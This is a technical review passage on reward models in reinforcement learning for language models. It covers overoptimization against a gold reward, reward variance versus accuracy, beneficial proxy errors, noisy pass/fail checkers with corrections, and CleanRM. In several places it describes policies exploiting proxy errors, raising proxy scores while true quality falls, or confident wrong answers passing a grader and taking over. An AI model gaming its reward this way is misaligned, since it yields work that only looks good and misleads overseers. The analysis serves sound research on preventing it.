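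Averaging runs breaks some of these ties, which helps if the responses differ in quality but can turn a harmless tie into noise if they are equally good. Suppose four equally good responses all get a 7 on the first run, and on the second run one gets an 8 while the others get a 7 again. The averages are 7, 7, 7 and 7.5. GRPO's advantages were all zero after the first run. After averaging, the response with the higher score gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if it had led by 5 points.

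## Accuracy, reward variance and true improvement: experiments with a gold reward

Benchmarks measure how well a reward model ranks existing responses, not how much a policy improves when it trains on the scores. To find out which properties of a reward model matter, researchers have to train many policies and measure each one's true quality repeatedly during training. Human judges are too expensive for that, so researchers usually use a strong reward model instead.

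### A reward model in place of human judges

Researchers choose a strong reward model and treat its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labels pairs of responses, normally by preferring the one it scores higher, and the researchers train weaker reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then train a policy on a proxy's scores and, during training, score samples of the policy's responses with the gold model. If the proxy's scores rise and the gold reward doesn't, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

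Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design at OpenAI. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

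gain = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. Larger proxies had nearly the same a and a smaller b, so their main benefit was that training could go further before it did harm.

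Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold reward at a given divergence and only made the policy stop earlier. The scale of the scores affects the optimum through the penalty, so this suggests that scale affects how far a policy moves more than the gold reward it earns at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may be sensitive to their training settings.

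*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance and that more data helped beyond that point. But they gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

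The main limit of the design is that the gold reward is a model. If it overrates long or confident answers, the proxies learn the same preference from its labels, and a policy that writes longer or more confident answers counts as improved. Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones, because annotators often disagree about a pair, whereas the OpenAI experiments always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better. The researchers had tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. Such experiments therefore measure how well a proxy transmits another model's preferences under favourable conditions.

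### Why training on an accurate reward model can be slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a gold reward to compare two properties of reward models, accuracy and reward variance. The reward variance for a prompt is the variance of the scores of responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on which of the two scores higher. Dividing the scores of the four blue-sky explanations by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged and cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.0025.

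A small variance means a small gradient. After subtracting the mean score as a baseline, the policy gradient is the average of (s − mean) · ∇ log π, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

‖gradient‖ ≤ √(reward variance) · √(average of ‖∇ log π‖²).

If the scores of all likely responses are close together, the gradient is close to zero even when every response is in the right order. This alone doesn't prove that learning is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues show that it can't. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the gradient stays small for some time. They obtain

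time ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The bound applies to the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount. The variance is measured over responses from the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen amount, the length of the responses, the KL coefficient and how strongly the weights affect the policy's outputs. The bound holds for both the gold reward and the proxy's scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, the minimum time grows with the inverse square root of the variance, so the same reduction multiplies it by about 32.

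Because this is only a lower bound, a high variance makes fast learning possible but doesn't guarantee it. The variance also includes the reward model's errors, so score noise increases it and lowers the minimum time without making the true reward rise any faster.

A second theorem, for the simplified policy, compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The other gives a single excellent response a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, but ranks those others in the wrong order, so it misranks almost every pair. With this inaccurate model, the policy concentrates on the excellent response in a time at most proportional to one over that response's initial probability. With the perfectly accurate model, the same improvement can take arbitrarily long.

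At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast improvement and others to slow improvement, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. How much accuracy matters also depends on the training method. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

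Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to response P and another only to response Q. A policy that often produces P and almost never Q learns quickly from the first model but slowly from the second, which gives nearly all its responses the same score. The second model works better for a policy that often produces Q and almost never P, so no single ranking of the two models is right for both policies.

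### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward and relabelled the data with it. They then trained the proxies on 33,135 examples and the policy on 8,284.

Five of the proxies differed in the fraction of their training prompts for which the comparisons were between the initial policy's own responses. For the other prompts, the comparisons were between UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from other models. The researchers built a sixth reward model with perfect accuracy and low reward variance by taking the gold reward and multiplying its scores by 0.001 for half of the policy's training prompts.

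They put all the reward models on one scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the fraction of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, including the arbitrary offsets. A reward model whose offsets vary widely therefore ends up with smaller differences within each prompt, even though RLOO's baseline removes the offsets.

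| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

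The policy trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. The gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on proxies, and in some cases it fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence.

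After one epoch, which covered half the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance. It correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.283 on the policy's own responses and −0.507 on UltraFeedback's. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940, was a simple average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of response.

These correlations come from very few reward models. The published rank correlations are possible only if there were six, which leaves out the gold reward. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the five trained proxies identically, so only the artificial sixth model separates the two properties. That model also lowers the correlations with accuracy, because it has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy needn't be negatively correlated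 with improvement for other sets of reward models. The rank correlation between variance and improvement was 0.714, and a random ordering of six models would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

The way they built the sixth model also limits what we can conclude from it. Multiplying all its scores by 0.001 would have had no effect, because putting the models on a common scale would have reversed the change. They instead shrank the scores on half the prompts, so training on this model is much like training on the gold reward with half the prompts missing. That is enough to prove that accuracy alone doesn't ensure fast learning, but it tests a reward model that separates responses on only some prompts, rather than one whose scores are close together on every prompt. The researchers report that changing the fraction of prompts or the scaling factor had little effect on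 the trends.

The proxies' early lead over the gold reward is harder to explain by variance alone. If a proxy's scores and the gold reward are jointly normal within each prompt, an accuracy of 66% corresponds to a correlation of 0.48. For the proxy with the highest variance, the part of the score that follows the gold reward then has a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.51 for the gold reward. If the rest of the score were just noise, training on the gold reward should have been faster from the start. One possible reason it wasn't is that the proxies started from the policy's fine-tuned weights. Their scores may depend on features that the policy can easily change, while a small policy may be unable to produce some of what the gold model rewards.

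### Other policies, public reward models and GRPO

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B. They also tried a different gold model, a different way of putting the scores on one scale, and an initial policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback instead of AlpacaFarm, the set of instructions used in the other runs. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the increase in gold reward after one epoch.

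| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different scale | 0.279 | 0.033 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.391 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The result for Pythia-2.8B is the strongest of the five. In the other four, variance alone predicted the improvement only weakly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it much better in all but the last, where the variances of the five trained proxies were too similar, between 0.685 and 0.755, to predict much.

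For the third row, the researchers divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. This gave every reward model the same average variance during training, so the original variance could no longer affect the gold reward by changing the overall size of the updates. The correlation between the original variance and the gold reward fell from 0.409 to 0.279.

Reward variance predicted the rise in the proxy's own scores much better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. Part of this correlation comes from how the rise is measured, because if two policies change in the same way, the score rises more for the one whose reward model spreads the responses further apart.

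In a second set of experiments, the researchers used four public reward models with different scores on the original RewardBench. The table shows how much each raised the gold reward in two epochs. The first row gives the RewardBench scores. The policies marked "Instruct" are Meta's instruction-tuned versions of Llama.

| Policy and method | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
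|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, RLOO | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RLOO | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
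| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

As the theory predicts, the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but came last for both Instruct models with RLOO. Some differences, such as those for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are too small to draw conclusions from, since they are about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

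The table gives less support to the idea that variance matters more than accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most in all six RLOO settings, but it produced the smallest gain in gold reward in four of them. It ranked 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the largest gain in gold reward in four of the six settings, so choosing a reward model by its benchmark score would often have worked here.

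With GRPO, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest gain for two of them, though its lead for one of these, Llama-3.2-1B, was within the variation between runs. The paper's settings give two responses per prompt, apparently for GRPO as well as RLOO. In groups of two, GRPO's advantages have the same size however far apart the scores are, so reward variance can't affect the strength of the update. The best reward model still depends on the policy under GRPO, but these runs can't show whether the variance of the scores is the reason.

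### Scaling up the scores

Razin and colleagues argue that if low variance slows training, scaling up the scores may not help, even though multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. When the variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and a larger scale amplifies that noise together with the signal, so the updates get larger but no more reliable. In preliminary experiments, scaling the scores didn't change the trends they had found.

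Scaling all rewards by a single factor should also have little effect because these runs used Adam. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so a constant factor on the whole gradient largely cancels. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they rescaled their reward models only after training, arguing that rescaling earlier would probably have made no difference. Their argument holds only without a KL penalty, and most of their runs had none.

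Adam also weakens the link between the theorem and practice. The theorem describes training in which the parameters move at a speed proportional to the gradient, so a gradient that is small overall means slow learning. Adam compensates for this, but not for one prompt contributing much less to the gradient than another in the same batch.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation does compensate for that. For the artificial model with perfect accuracy, GRPO would recover the gold reward's own advantages almost exactly, because the model's scores are the gold rewards divided by a thousand. With a learned reward model, small differences between scores may be mostly error, which the division would enlarge. Razin and colleagues leave open whether better forms of scaling could help, especially with more responses per prompt. They also suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between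 the scores of good and bad responses.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that an error's effect depends on where it pushes the policy. Their theory looks at a single prompt and a policy that turns one number per response, its logit, into probabilities. If no two responses share features, exact policy gradient changes the logit of response y at the speed

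π(y) · [s(y) − average score],

which is its probability times its advantage.

In the familiar kind of harmful error, a bad response gets the highest score and the policy learns to produce it. A bad response with a middling score can also do harm. If it is common and scores above the policy's average, its probability grows at first, which can delay the move to better responses.

Some errors are benign. When a bad response scores below the policy's average, training lowers its probability whether the score is slightly or far too low. The error is harmful if the low-scoring response was really the best. In a small group, even an otherwise benign error can do some damage, because it shifts the baseline for the other responses.

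Errors on very rare responses are also benign, because the speed contains the response's probability. This remains true with exact gradients, where even responses that the policy would almost never sample enter the calculation. However, the formal guarantee is most useful for short training, because for features of length 1, the initial probability that the theorem allows shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 with each additional unit of training time.

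#### How a mediocre response can trap training

Surprisingly, an error in the proxy reward can help training. Suppose a prompt has an excellent response with a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and a bad one with −1, which are the rewards in one of the paper's simulations. If the policy gives them probabilities of 1%, 93% and 6% (invented for this example), the average reward is 0.69. The table compares training on the gold reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

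| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Speed of logit | Proxy score | Speed of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.003 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 93% | 0.8 | +0.099 | −1 | −0.019 |
| Bad | 6% | −1 | −0.102 | −1 | −0.001 |

With the gold reward, the excellent response has about three times the advantage of the mediocre one, but the mediocre one is so common that its logit grows 32 times as fast. Because probabilities sum to one, the excellent response becomes rarer even though its logit is rising. As the mediocre response approaches 100%, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the rate of change of every logit approaches zero. The excellent response still has an advantage of 0.2, but its probability is too small for this to have much effect. With the wrong score, the policy moves directly to the excellent response.

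Initial reward variance would have suggested the opposite, since in this example it is 0.18 with the gold reward and 0.04 with the proxy. Shang and colleagues note that the gold reward also has the higher initial variance in their theorem. Training slows down because the variance collapses once the policy has settled on the mediocre response, which can't be detected by measuring variance before training.

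They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough. If p is its initial probability, training on the gold reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training on the proxy takes at most order 1/p. The ratio between these grows slowly as p falls, and is only 2.9 when p is one in a million, ignoring the constants in the two bounds. The proof gives a minimum delay, so the actual delay may be longer.

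The result also depends on responses having nothing in common. In a language model, an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. The paper shows that if the mediocre and excellent responses have similar features, rewarding the mediocre one may be harmless or even necessary for reaching the excellent one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer, and the policy may never reach the excellent response. A developer who can't tell which case applies can't safely introduce beneficial errors on purpose.

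An experiment with a rule-based checker shows that the trap can occur in a real language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formal instructions in each response. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard initially, both rewards tended to work well. But the initial probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better, because in some cases with very unequal instructions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

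#### Does harm-aware accuracy predict better?

Shang and colleagues use the theory to modify accuracy. Each test example has one preferred response and one or more rejected ones. Under ordinary accuracy, an example is correct if the preferred response scores higher than every rejected one. Under their harm-aware accuracy, it is also correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average score on that prompt. For example, if the average is 0.6, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.4, the ordinary error is counted as correct because training would make the rejected response less likely anyway. The measure requires samples from the policy, which take little compute compared with a training run.

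They tested it on four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each policy with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, with three runs for each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward and wasn't among the 13. For each policy, the researchers compared the reward models' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by the increase in gold reward.

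Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these results is strong on its own. The improvement over ordinary accuracy is more credible because similar trends appeared with a different set of prompts, another gold model and win rates judged by a GPT model.

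They also measured regret, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy typically led to lower regret than choosing by ordinary accuracy. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, choosing by RewardBench score would have given a regret of 16% for Pythia-1B with RLOO and 49% with GRPO, but zero for four of the other policies with RLOO.

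Another variant gave more weight to examples whose responses were likely under the policy. This didn't help consistently, so errors on unlikely responses are probably not the main reason that accuracy predicts so poorly. The choice of test prompts mattered more. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a markedly worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy. Shang and colleagues suspect that any measure based only on rankings can predict only so well, since a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

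## What happens when noise is added or corrected: the experiments

A reward model's errors result from its training, so researchers can't set the amount of error in advance. To control it, they start with correct pass-or-fail verdicts from a rule-based checker that has the known right answers, then flip a chosen share of the verdicts at random before training on them.

### Two error rates and one number

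With pass-or-fail rewards, the noise comes down to two rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that fail. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such noise only slows training or can change where it ends. Their answer depends on

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

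which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that ignores correctness has a J of 0, and one that passes wrong responses more often than correct ones has a negative J.

The average reward of correct responses is 1 minus the false negative rate, and the average reward of wrong responses is the false positive rate. The difference between the two averages is J. Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference alone, and GRPO's division turns it into

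average advantage of correct responses − average advantage of wrong ones = J/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If a checker passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 30% of correct ones, J is 0.5. When the policy is right half the time, σ is about 0.5 with or without this noise, so the gap in advantage falls from 2 to 1.

In the simplest version of the theory, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, the share p of wrong responses to a prompt changes at the speed

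−η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and at zero the policy drifts without direction. This is what Rad and colleagues mean by "rate, not fate": noise with a positive J makes learning slower but leads to the same place.

They add a rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed, but their equation gives a larger slowdown once the policy is good. With both error rates at 25%, which gives a J of 0.5, learning runs at half its clean speed when the policy is right 50% of the time, a third when it is right 90% of the time and a ninth at 99%. This happens because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the advantages from clean rewards when failures are rare. Random flips keep the standard deviation above 0.4, which removes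 most of that enlargement. Without the division, the slowdown would be a factor of two at every pass rate.

#### Flipping the verdicts of a code checker

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, which they checked with unit tests. They used GRPO on 10,239 training problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

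| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts, but the speeds fit less well. A slightly misleading checker wiped out nearly all of the model's ability in the same number of steps that a perfect checker needed to add 8 points, although the equation predicts a much weaker effect for the misleading one. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote responses that exceeded the length limit. The training program gives those responses a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

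The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that the type of error matters too. The paper cites the better result with false negatives as support for its law about late training, but the law predicts the opposite. Under that law, the error rate falls with the square of training time when there are no false negatives, and only in proportion to training time when there are some. The result agrees with the formula J/σ at the pass rate where this model started. When 87% of responses are wrong, a checker that passes 70% of the wrong ones produces a large σ, while a checker with only false negatives produces a small one. With large groups, the model should therefore learn 2.3 times as fast from the checker with false negatives. With groups of eight, the advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because in most groups every response fails and the model learns nothing from them.

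These runs stopped long before accuracy levelled off, so they can't confirm that noisy and clean training end in the same place. With a KL penalty, they don't. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise then lowers the accuracy at which training settles, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own analysis of the penalty. In the first paper's model, the final share c of correct responses satisfies

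c = 1 / (1 + [(1 − c_ref)/c_ref] · e^(−J/(βσ))),

where c_ref is the reference model's share and σ depends on c. Suppose c_ref is 50% and both error rates are 20%. With β = 1, training settles at 78% instead of nearly 100%. With β = 0.04, the loss is far below a tenth of a percentage point. At the penalties that developers commonly use with GRPO, the theory therefore predicts that noise mainly costs time.

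### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a program can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues borrow the adjustment from research on classifiers with noisy labels. They replace each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − false positive rate) / J.

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a failure. A correct response passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 · 1.6 − 0.3 · 0.4 = 1. A wrong response passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2 · 1.6 − 0.8 · 0.4 = 0. Both averages equal the true reward, although every individual corrected reward is off by at least 0.4.

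Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels the false positive rate, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. The paper proves that this restores the expected gradient to its clean size, but it also enlarges the noise by the same factor. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so this factor is constant throughout the run, and the Adam-family optimiser largely cancels it. The correction still weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. A J of 0.5 shifts that balance as much as halving the experiments' β of 0.01 would. The larger gradients also reach the cap on gradient size more often.

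In GRPO, the correction alone has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels both the subtraction and the factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor as well. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that random flips would produce, and divide by the square root of the result. In the example, with the policy right half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99, of which the flips account for 0.74. The remaining 0.25 is the variance of clean rewards.

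The experiments use groups of five responses, which estimate this variance poorly. If two of the five pass, the estimate is 0.48, nearly twice the maximum possible variance of a pass-or-fail reward. If four pass, it is −0.08. The method replaces negative estimates with a small positive constant, and dividing by the square root of that constant gives very large advantages. With a constant of 0.01, the one failure in a group with four passes would get an advantage of −16, compared with −2 in ordinary GRPO.

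#### Results with flipped answers

The main experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, with Dr. GRPO and ten passes over the training data. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 5%, 15% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
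| 10%, 20% | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row, but probably not only by countering noise. At the three lightest noise levels, the corrected Llama model did better than the one trained on perfect rewards, even though corrected rewards contain no information that perfect rewards lack. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as a regulariser. Another possible explanation is that it weakened the effective KL penalty. A run with uncorrected rewards and a smaller β would have tested this.

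Chance is a third possible explanation, since the researchers used one fixed seed for all experiments and reported no repeats. Their GRPO results allow a rough check. In one comparison, they applied the correction without the new divisor, which they argue leaves every advantage unchanged. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. But if both versions used the same training data, their results differed only because of chance or implementation details, and the 3.7-point drop is larger than the complete method's gain with either reward model (2.7 and 2.8 points).

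The effect of the noise also depended strongly on the model. On the harder MATH problems, error rates of 30% and 40% cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction recovered 6.7 of the lost percentage points. The same noise barely affected Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 52.6% with it and 52.8% without it.

#### Wrong estimates of the error rates

In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues analyze the effects of estimation errors only in theory. If the true J is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 83% of the size they would have without noise and keep their signs. By the paper's bound, an estimate of J from 747 correct and 747 wrong examples is within 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. An error of that size matters little for Dr. GRPO unless J is so close to zero that the estimate could have the wrong sign.

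GRPO's corrected divisor is more fragile. Suppose the checker actually has a 20% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate, and the policy is right 90% of the time. The checker then passes 65% of responses. A developer who overestimates the error rates at 30% and 40% would calculate that 117% of responses are correct, which gives a variance of −0.19. Larger groups don't help, because the variance estimate is negative even without sampling error.

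### From flipped verdicts to learned scores

El Mansouri and colleagues also applied their method to existing reward models. They counted a positive score as a pass and a negative one as a failure. To estimate the error rates, they used reference answers and corrupted half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs. The accuracies below are for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, in percent before and after the correction.

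| Reward model | False positives | False negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |

The correction again helped in each case. With a third reward model, whose J was only 0.24, it raised accuracy on programming problems from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama.

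But J ranks the two mathematics graders in the wrong order. The grader with the higher J led to worse policies for both language models, with and without the correction, and the GRPO runs show the same order. One likely reason is that the error rates were measured on spoiled reference answers, while training depends on the grader's errors on the policy's own responses. The threshold is also a problem, because a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has no meaningful zero. Its two error rates therefore partly reflect where its scores happen to fall relative to the threshold.

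Part of the theory carries over to continuous scores. The counterpart of J is the average score of good responses minus the average score of bad ones, and dividing this difference by the standard deviation again gives the gap in advantage. As long as good responses score higher on average, the expected update favours them as a class.

With a learned grader, J is not guaranteed to stay constant. The flips in these experiments are random, so every wrong response has the same chance of passing, whereas a learned grader tends to pass the same kind of wrong response each time. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, 40% are wrong and always fail, and 10% are wrong but always pass because of their confident tone. The false positive rate is 20% and J is 0.8, which looks safe. Training removes the responses that fail. If the others keep their relative proportions, 17% of the remaining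 responses are wrong, and because all of these wrong responses pass, J has fallen to zero. With random flips at the same initial rates, training would have eliminated the wrong responses.

The outcome can be worse than 17%. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of response earn the same reward, GRPO makes the kind that starts out most common crowd out the rest. In this case, their result implies that a wrong kind of answer that always passes can take over if it is initially more common than any one correct kind. They allow for error rates that change during training, but tested only fixed ones.

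### Cleaner training data for the reward model

Instead of correcting the rewards, developers can correct the labels from which the reward model learns. The error rate can then differ from one example to the next. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for labels that call a single response good or bad. Let μ be the chance that annotators labelled a truly good response bad, and ν the chance of the opposite error, both for one specific response. If the label says good, the corrected loss is

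[(1 − ν) · loss if good − μ · loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν),

and the formula for the other label is its mirror image. As with the corrected rewards, the average over random label errors equals the loss on the true label. Because μ and ν vary, the correction now changes how much each example counts, where a single pair of rates only rescaled the whole update.

A small network reads the response and estimates the rates. The researchers set aside 5% of the data as clean for training this network. The method uses the network's estimates to guess the true label of each noisy example, and training adjusts the estimates until the noisy examples with their guessed labels resemble the clean examples. Optimal transport measures the resemblance by matching the two sets of examples so that the total difference between matched examples is as small as possible. The difference is larger if the two labels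 differ or if the texts are far apart in the language model's internal representation.

Pan and colleagues took three public datasets, treated their labels as true and flipped some of them at rates that varied between responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the severity of harm, a reward model trained on the noisy labels explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels. Training with CleanRM, which estimates individual error rates, raised this to 80%, while the best of 20 competing methods reached 77%. CleanRM's result fell to 69% when the researchers replaced the individual rates with a single rate for all labels, so most of the improvement came from estimating how the error rate varied.

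They then used GRPO to train two policies on reward models from this dataset, and tested the policies on three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a language model, judged whether each answer was safe. The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Policy and test | Uncorrected labels | Best competing method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
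| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The researchers tested six reward models in this way, and the more accurately a model had predicted the clean labels, the safer its policy was, without exception. The scores come without error margins, but such a regular pattern is hard to explain by chance. In the gold-reward experiments, by contrast, accuracy was only weakly linked to improvement. A clear ranking was more likely here because the reward models shared one architecture and one dataset and differed mainly in how they handled the noise.

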